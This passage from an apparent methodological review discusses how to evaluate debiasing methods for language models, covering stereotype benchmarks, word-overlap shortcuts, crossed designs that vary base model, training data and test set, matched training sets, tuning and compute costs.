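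CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to its counterpart, and the ideal score is 50%. RedditBias compares the probabilities of sentences about two groups, and the ideal score is 0.

| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | Original text | Debiased text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | CrowS-Pairs | 52.5% | 51.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CrowS-Pairs | 63.8% | 64.4% | 61.6% |
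| Llama 3.1 8B | CrowS-Pairs | 64.1% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RedditBias | −1.42 | −1.17 | −1.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RedditBias | −1.24 | −0.80 | −1.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RedditBias | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |

The original text improved Llama 8B more than the debiased text did on both tests, which a comparison of only the first and last columns would miss. Debiased text beat original text in only one of the six rows, for Llama 1B on CrowS-Pairs. Each result seems to come from a single run, so the small differences may be noise, but the change from −4.75 to −1.16 can't be due to debiasing.

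The debiased text did have an effect that these tests missed. It made all three models use more female words than the original text did when they completed sentences about people in various jobs. This reduced Llama 8B's imbalance from 0.30 to 0.03 for jobs stereotyped as male, but increased it from 0.10 to 0.24 for jobs stereotyped as female.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method as independent of the base model after trying it on five. The largest has about one billion parameters, and only BERT and GPT-2 went through the full set of tests.

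### Putting a known bias into a generative model

To compare biased with unbiased training data, researchers need to control the bias, for example by filtering an existing dataset. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filters restaurant reviews, keeping only the positive ones that mention ambiance and the negative ones that don't. Ambiance then perfectly predicts the label in the 4,038 training examples, and 4,279 reviews that break this rule serve as a test. Filtering also changes which reviews the model is trained on, so an unfiltered sample isn't a perfect control.

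*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studies why Tülu 3, an openly documented model, tends to write "I hope it is correct" when it answers two-part maths problems. The researchers trained models on different numbers of examples containing the phrase, and on the same examples with the phrase deleted. Models trained on more examples with the phrase used it more often, and models trained without the phrase never used it, so the habit came from post-training and not from pretraining.

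Bias can also come from examples added to the training data. In their MASCRDM experiments, Zhang and colleagues mixed StereoSet's stereotypes into Alpaca, a general collection of about 52,000 instructions and answers. Their main comparison doesn't include a model trained on Alpaca alone, so it doesn't show how much bias the added examples caused.

Islam and colleagues add one new word to a model's vocabulary, standing for an invented country, and train only the vectors for that word on 500 short texts that express a stereotype, such as that people from there are always late. Because the existing weights don't change, the model behaves exactly as before on text without the new word, which makes it a good control. The same procedure raised stereotype strength from 1.34 to 2.00 in Llama 3B but only from 0.79 to 0.97 in Gemma 9B. Since the same biased data can produce different amounts of bias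 in different base models, researchers need to measure the bias in each model before they compare how well a method removes it.

### What doesn't carry over from stereotypes to shortcuts

Unlike HANS and PAWS, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs have no right answers. Ideally, a model favors neither of two sentences, but it can also reach that result by getting worse at modeling language. A better score on these tests is therefore not evidence that a method would raise accuracy on HANS.

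Models also tend to learn the two kinds of bias at different stages, social stereotypes mostly in pretraining and shortcuts such as word overlap from the labelled data used for fine-tuning. Chand and colleagues' techniques alter a finished model and involve no biased task data, so their 31.5% doesn't estimate how often debiasing against word overlap would strengthen another shortcut. Ravichander and colleagues' experiments on classifiers are much better evidence on that question. The stereotype research does add evidence that a technique's effect can change direction from one generative model to the next.

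### Base models with an unknown history

BERT's developers described the text they used, but the pretraining data for many newer models is secret. Stacey and colleagues note that some of their test sets may have been in the closed models' training data, which weakens one of their main comparisons. DeBERTa-large, trained on all 550,000 SNLI examples, got 48.4% on the hard tests, at least 11 points below each closed model trained on 10,000. The closed models are probably much better at the task, but nobody outside the companies can check how much of the lead comes from having trained on the tests. For the same reason, a test that is out-of-distribution for the fine-tuning data may not be out-of-distribution for the base model.

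Developers also train many models to avoid harmful stereotypes before release, so a debiasing method may start from a model they have already debiased in an unknown way. Gemma 9B's low starting score in the BiasGym experiments might reflect such training, or something else about the model. A small gain on Gemma 9B could mean that the method is weak or that the model had little bias left to remove.

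These studies also don't compare several pretraining runs of the same model, as researchers can do for BERT with the MultiBERTs. When a method works on Llama and fails on Qwen, the difference could therefore also be due to chance.

With open weights, other researchers can at least repeat the experiment on the same model, but with a closed model they may not be able to. Stacey and colleagues used the version of GPT-4o-mini dated July 18, 2024. Once OpenAI stops offering that version for fine-tuning, nobody outside the company can rerun the experiment, and a different result on its successor won't show whether the original finding was wrong.

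## How can one experiment vary the base model, the training data and the test set?

A researcher can fine-tune every base model with and without the debiasing method, on both a biased and an unbiased training set, and score all the resulting models on the same tests. Statisticians call this a crossed design because it combines every base model with every training set and every test. With four base models, there are 16 kinds of model to train, each with several random seeds. The design can reveal effects that separate experiments miss, such as a method helping a weak model on biased data but damaging a strong one on unbiased data.

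### The gain for each combination

Write S(m, d, t) for the score of base model m on test t after ordinary fine-tuning on training data d, and S′(m, d, t) for its score after debiasing, both averaged over seeds. The gain is

G(m, d, t) = S′(m, d, t) − S(m, d, t)

The usual experiment reports G for BERT-base, MNLI and HANS, and again for MNLI's development set. The crossed design fills in a whole grid, from which a reader needs mainly these figures:

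- The gain on biased data is G(m, biased, t).
- The harm on unbiased data is −G(m, unbiased, t), where t is a test on which the biased feature doesn't predict the label.
- The difference is D(m, t) = G(m, biased, t) − G(m, unbiased, t). It estimates how much of the gain depends on the bias being in the training data. If a method also helps for some other reason, for example because it trains for longer, that help appears in both terms and largely cancels out.
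- The spread is the range of G over the base models, for the same training data and test.

The numbers in this table are invented. They are accuracies on a single test where the biased feature doesn't predict the label.

| Base model | Biased data, ordinary → debiased (%) | Gain | Unbiased data, ordinary → debiased (%) | Gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (weakest) | 60 → 72 | +12 | 74 → 73 | −1 | 13 |
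| B | 68 → 73 | +5 | 77 → 76 | −1 | 6 |
| C | 75 → 77 | +2 | 80 → 77 | −3 | 5 |
| D (strongest) | 82 → 79 | −3 | 86 → 81 | −5 | 2 |
| Average | | +4 | | −2.5 | 6.5 |

The average gain on biased data is 4 points, but the results range from a 12-point gain for model A to a 3-point loss for model D, a spread of 15. Someone using D should therefore not use the method. The difference for D is still positive because the method counteracts the bias by about 2 points, but it also does about 5 points of damage unrelated to the bias.

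The two ordinary scores show that training on biased data lowers A's score by 14 points (74 − 60) but D's by only 4. Debiasing recovers 12 of A's 14 points, while D had little to recover.

The difference between two gains is noisier than either gain. If each gain has a standard error of 1.3 points, as in the five-seed example from *Mind the Trade-off*, the standard error of their difference is √2 × 1.3, or 1.8 points. A difference below about 3.6 points, or two standard errors, could then be due to chance. These standard errors cover only variation across seeds. Estimating uncertainty about the pretrained checkpoint requires several checkpoints and the multi-bootstrap.

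### What published protocols include

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven debiasing methods with ordinary training on image classification and on answering questions about images. They used the same network for every method on a given dataset and tuned each method's settings. They recommend comparing several methods under fair conditions, using data in which researchers can set the number and strength of the biases, testing for both biases specified to the method and biases that aren't, and disclosing whether the test distribution influenced the choice of settings.

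The Biased MNIST dataset has seven biases at once, including the color of the digit, its position and the texture of the background. Each digit has a usual value for each of these features, which appears in 70% of its training images. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group of examples with the highest loss, raised accuracy on a dataset of celebrity faces from 80.3% to 88.5% but lowered it on Biased MNIST from 42.0% to 27.2%. From the same baselines, LfF lowered accuracy on the faces to 77.8% and raised it on Biased MNIST to 56.6%. The face results come from single runs, but a swing this large is hard to attribute to chance.

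Shrestha and colleagues deliberately kept the base model fixed. They varied the strength of the bias only between 50% and 90%, and included no unbiased condition.

Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020) ran the closest published experiment on language, in *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*. They recommend evaluating debiasing methods on more than one test set, with more than one base model, and on training data with and without the bias. Their method extends each training sentence with a short summary of who did what, and leaves test sentences unchanged. After "Someone takes the drink, then holds it", for example, it lists "takes" with "Someone" and "the drink", and "holds" with "Someone" and "it".

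For biased data they used MNLI, and for data without word-overlap bias they used SWAG, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a described situation. A classifier that saw only overlap features got 65% on MNLI but 26% on SWAG, about the same as guessing. For SWAG they also built three challenge sets, by replacing one wrong ending with a near-copy of the premise that has its subject and object swapped, its verb replaced by an antonym, or a name changed. The table shows gains in points, averaged over five seeds:

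| Base model | MNLI development set | HANS | SWAG development set | Swapped subject and object | Antonym | Changed name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | +0.2 | +3.5 | −2.0 | +19.4 | +18.0 | +8.0 |
| XLNet | −0.5 | +1.1 | −2.4 | +26.3 | +25.1 | +19.6 |
| RoBERTa | −0.2 | −1.9 | −1.7 | +11.8 | +16.0 | +14.5 |

The average gain of 0.9 points on HANS combines a gain for BERT and a loss for RoBERTa, although chance could explain much of either. A researcher who tested only RoBERTa trained on MNLI would have dropped the method. But when trained on SWAG, RoBERTa gained 12 to 16 points on the challenge sets.

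The experiment can't show that the bias in the training data caused this, because MNLI and SWAG are also different tasks with different challenge sets, and any of these differences could be responsible. Moosavi and colleagues also left the product of experts and confidence regularization out of the SWAG experiments, because these methods need biased examples to detect. Including them would have shown whether they do harm when there are no such examples.

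The crossed design with matched training sets combines parts of several such protocols. None of them includes all the parts.

### Choosing the base models

Gains on HANS often depend on how well a model does before debiasing, so the base models should cover a wide range of pre-debiasing scores on the challenge set. Parameter count is a poor substitute for these scores, as GPT2-medium's low score on HANS showed. One possible set, with scores reported by Korakakis and colleagues, is BERT-base (62%), GPT2-large (71%), RoBERTa-large (75%) and T5-3B (79%). These models also differ in architecture, but all are old, so a new study should include at least one recent open-weight model.

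Researchers should not compute gains with the same seeds they used to select the models. Suppose two base models are equally good, but one has an unlucky ordinary run and scores three points too low. That model will look weaker than it is, and its gain will look three points larger. Noise in the ordinary scores can therefore make weak models appear to gain more. Using fresh runs for the final comparison removes the selection error. To study whether weaker models gain more, a researcher can use one set of ordinary runs to rank the models and another to compute the gains.

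A stronger model may also rely on a bias that a weaker one can't use. Shrestha and colleagues found that their network mostly ignored the position of the digit. Its accuracy differed by only 2 to 9 points between images where the position matched the digit and those where it didn't. When they added layers that encode position in the image, the gap grew to between 11 and 26 points. With the original network alone, a method's effect on position bias would have been almost impossible to measure.

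Before debiasing, it is therefore worth checking that the bias lowers each model's ordinary score. *SpurBreast* (2025) includes such a check for two image networks trained on breast scans. When the strength of the scanner's magnet predicted the label in the training data, accuracy was nearly perfect in validation but dropped to around 50% on the test set. With other features that were equally easy to correlate with the label, test accuracy stayed above 70%, which leaves a debiasing method much less to correct.

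Research on social stereotypes has varied the base model for longer. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) compares several techniques on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and measures how they affect language modeling and performance on other tasks.

### Building matched training sets

The biased and unbiased training sets should have the same size, the same share of each label and, as far as possible, the same sentences. Adding an artificial cue is the most exact way to do this. Using SNLI, He and colleagues gave each training example a cue that showed the right label with probability p and a random label otherwise. In the test data, the cue was always random. Weak bias had little effect on ordinary models, but their accuracy fell clearly once p was above 0.6, and by about 20% at p = 0.9.

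*Learning from others' mistakes* uses a similar cue, a digit before the hypothesis, in 20,000 MNLI examples. Here the digit stands for the right label with probability p and for one of the two *wrong* labels otherwise. This small change matters for the unbiased condition:

| Setting | Random label otherwise: cue is right | Wrong label otherwise: cue is right |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 33% (unbiased) | 0% |
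| p = 1/3 | 56% | 33% (unbiased) |
| p = 0.9 | 93% | 90% |

With the second recipe, the data is far from unbiased at p = 0, because the digit never indicates the correct label and so always rules out one of the three. A researcher who used p = 0 as the control would be comparing two biased datasets.

An artificial cue is unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, which makes it unlike word overlap. A good experiment therefore also includes a natural bias, which the researcher can strengthen or remove by choosing which examples to keep. Kuang and colleagues give a general recipe for setting the strength of a bias while keeping the labels balanced. Applied to 30,000 inference examples, of which 6,000 have high word overlap, it gives these counts:

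| Training set | Pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | High overlap | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Unbiased | Other | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Biased | High overlap | 5,400 | 300 | 300 |
| Biased | Other | 4,600 | 9,700 | 9,700 |

In the biased set, 90% of the high-overlap pairs are entailment, compared with a third in the unbiased set. By Kuang and colleagues' definitions, the bias has a magnitude of 0.93 and a prevalence of 0.2 at their threshold of 0.1. Keeping the labels balanced reduces entailment to 19% of the other pairs, so low overlap becomes weak evidence against entailment.

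MNLI has only 261 non-entailed pairs with complete word overlap, so an unbiased set could contain at most about 390 pairs with complete overlap. "High overlap" must therefore mean something looser, such as 80% of the words. Many of the 261 pairs also contain negation. Relying on them could strengthen that shortcut, so the researcher should check other known cues after resampling.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, argue against relying on such balanced sets because they think filtering removes the obvious biases and leaves subtle ones that are harder to track. They propose strengthening the biases in the training set instead, and testing on examples that contradict them. They removed the conflicting examples from four datasets, keeping 79% of MNLI, and trained RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large on the rest. Accuracy on the conflicting test examples fell by an average of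 10 to 32 points compared with training on the full data, depending on how they identified those examples.

Their argument is a good reason to include a strongly biased training set, but the experiment still needs the unbiased one to measure harm. For this purpose, the unbiased set only needs to be free of the named bias, since any other biases are present in both conditions.

But removing every conflicting example goes too far for testing most debiasing methods. Standard methods gained little or nothing on these amplified sets, perhaps because they give more weight to conflicting examples and few or none were left. Reif and Schwartz found that putting a small number back helped ordinary models a lot. He and colleagues similarly found that even a model debiased with exact knowledge of the cue lost accuracy at high p, because it had too few good examples to learn from. A study should therefore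 state how many conflicting examples its biased set contains, such as the 600 high-overlap ones in the table above.

### Tests that differ only in the bias

For an artificial cue, a researcher can build three tests from the same sentences: one in which the cue predicts the label as it does in the biased training data, one in which the cue is unrelated to the label, and one in which it predicts the wrong label. *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (Gowda, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used all three kinds of test, plus a fourth from a source absent from the training data, mostly on medical images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) used a similar set, with a reversed test in which 95% of the images show combinations of cue and label that were rare in training.

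In one experiment, Gowda and colleagues trained networks to detect a lung condition in chest X-rays from two hospitals. The hospital predicted the diagnosis in 95% of the training cases. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The debiasing method resamples the training data so that the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis.

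| Test | Ordinary training | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doesn't predict the diagnosis | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Hospital points to the wrong diagnosis | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| X-rays from another hospital | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The ordinary network ranked patients almost exactly backwards on the reversed test, where relying on the hospital gave the wrong answer. The debiased network did equally well on all three tests, which is much stronger evidence for the method than a gain on any one of them. Its gain over the ordinary network ranges from 0.10 to 0.64 depending on the test, so a paper that reported only the reversed test would greatly overstate the improvement a doctor in a new hospital could expect.

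Experimenters cannot reverse the word-overlap cue without changing the sentences. Testing this natural bias therefore requires challenge sets for the targeted bias and for other biases, as well as datasets from different sources.

### Tuning without the challenge set

Every combination of base model and training data should get the same number of tuning trials with and without debiasing. Using the same search procedure for every method can still give them unequal numbers of trials. Shrestha and colleagues tried 12 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each method and then searched the method's own settings. Ordinary training has no settings of its own, so it got only 12 trials, while one method had up to 36 further combinations. A fairer search would give ordinary training the same number of extra trials and use them to vary other things, such as the length of training, which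 matters a great deal on HANS.

Methods that continue training an already trained model need a baseline that is trained further for equally long. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which trains language models on pairs of better and worse answers, compares continued and fresh training with the same settings and budget. It also uses separate streams of random numbers for data generation and training, so that changing one step doesn't alter the random choices in another. Otherwise, the biased and unbiased runs could differ in the order of their examples as well as in the bias.

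The choice of validation data can decide the result. Shrestha and colleagues measured this with a score that weights each group g by its share of the training data, p_g, raised to a power α:

Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α · Acc_g / Σ p_g^α

Suppose a model gets 95% accuracy on a majority group that makes up nine tenths of the data and 50% on the minority. Its score is 90.5% at α = 1, which corresponds to ordinary validation data, 72.5% at α = 0, where both groups count equally, and 54.5% at α = −1, which favors the minority. Selecting settings with different values of α changed accuracy on the rarest group of faces most for three of the methods that had done well on that dataset. A gain that appears only after tuning at α = 0 or below is of little use to someone who doesn't know the groups.

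Tuning on validation data from the same source as the training data avoids that problem, but it tends to select the weakest version of a method, because debiasing usually lowers in-distribution accuracy somewhat. For debiased focal loss, it might select γ = 0, which is ordinary training. One solution is to tune the learning rate and training length on in-distribution data but fix the debiasing strength beforehand, either at its published default or at a value chosen on a different bias. The researcher then uses the same value for biased and unbiased data, because a user who doesn't know which kind they have can't choose a separate value for each.

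### What it costs

Korakakis and colleagues report that training on MNLI took 4 hours in the ordinary way, 5 with InterpoLL and 39 with CNC. Four base models, two training sets and five seeds make 40 runs with each kind of training. If every run took that long, the totals would be:

| Experiment | InterpoLL and baseline (hours) | CNC and baseline (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual: 1 model, 1 training set, 5 seeds | 45 | 215 |
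| Crossed: 4 models, 2 training sets, 5 seeds | 360 | 1,720 |
| Cheaper: 2 models, 2 training sets, 3 seeds | 108 | 516 |

These figures are rough, because the main experiments in that paper use BERT-base and larger models take longer. But a matched set of 30,000 examples is less than a tenth the size of MNLI, so the 360 hours would shrink to about 28 if training time is proportional to size. Extra test sets add almost no time, because the models are already trained. Further methods can share the ordinary runs, so minimax training, at 5 hours a run, would add 200 hours instead of 360.

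Tuning may take longer than the experiment itself. Running eight trials for each of the eight combinations of model and training set, with and without InterpoLL, takes 576 hours on the full training sets. Tuning on a smaller sample is faster, but may lead to settings that suit only small datasets.

The smaller version keeps only the weakest and strongest base models and uses three seeds instead of five. It can still show that a method helps one model and harms the other, or that it does damage on unbiased data. But two models are too few to tell whether a difference in results comes from their strength or from something else about them, and using three seeds makes standard errors about 30% larger. Dropping the unbiased training set instead would halve the number of runs but lose all the information about harm, which seems a worse trade-off.

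### Two objections

A company that has already chosen a model mostly needs results for that model. It can fix the base model m, test the method on it and ignore the average over others. It still has to vary the test set, and the training data too if it will fine-tune on new datasets. Researchers who propose a new method need to test it on several models because they don't know which one their readers will use. Companies also replace their models, and results on several give at least some idea of whether to expect the same gain from the next one.

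A team that will train only on MNLI and knows that it contains word-overlap bias doesn't need unbiased data, because it can measure everything it needs on MNLI. But a team can know that a bias exists without knowing whether it is strong and common enough for debiasing to help. In the experiments by Kuang and colleagues, LfF did harm when only one color was strongly biased.

The unbiased condition also helps to explain a gain. With added sentence summaries, BERT-base gained up to 19 points on challenge sets for word overlap after training on SWAG, where overlap doesn't predict the answer. The summaries can't have produced this gain by stopping the model from learning an overlap shortcut from SWAG's labels. Part of a method's gain on MNLI might also have another cause, and without matched unbiased data there is no way to tell how much.
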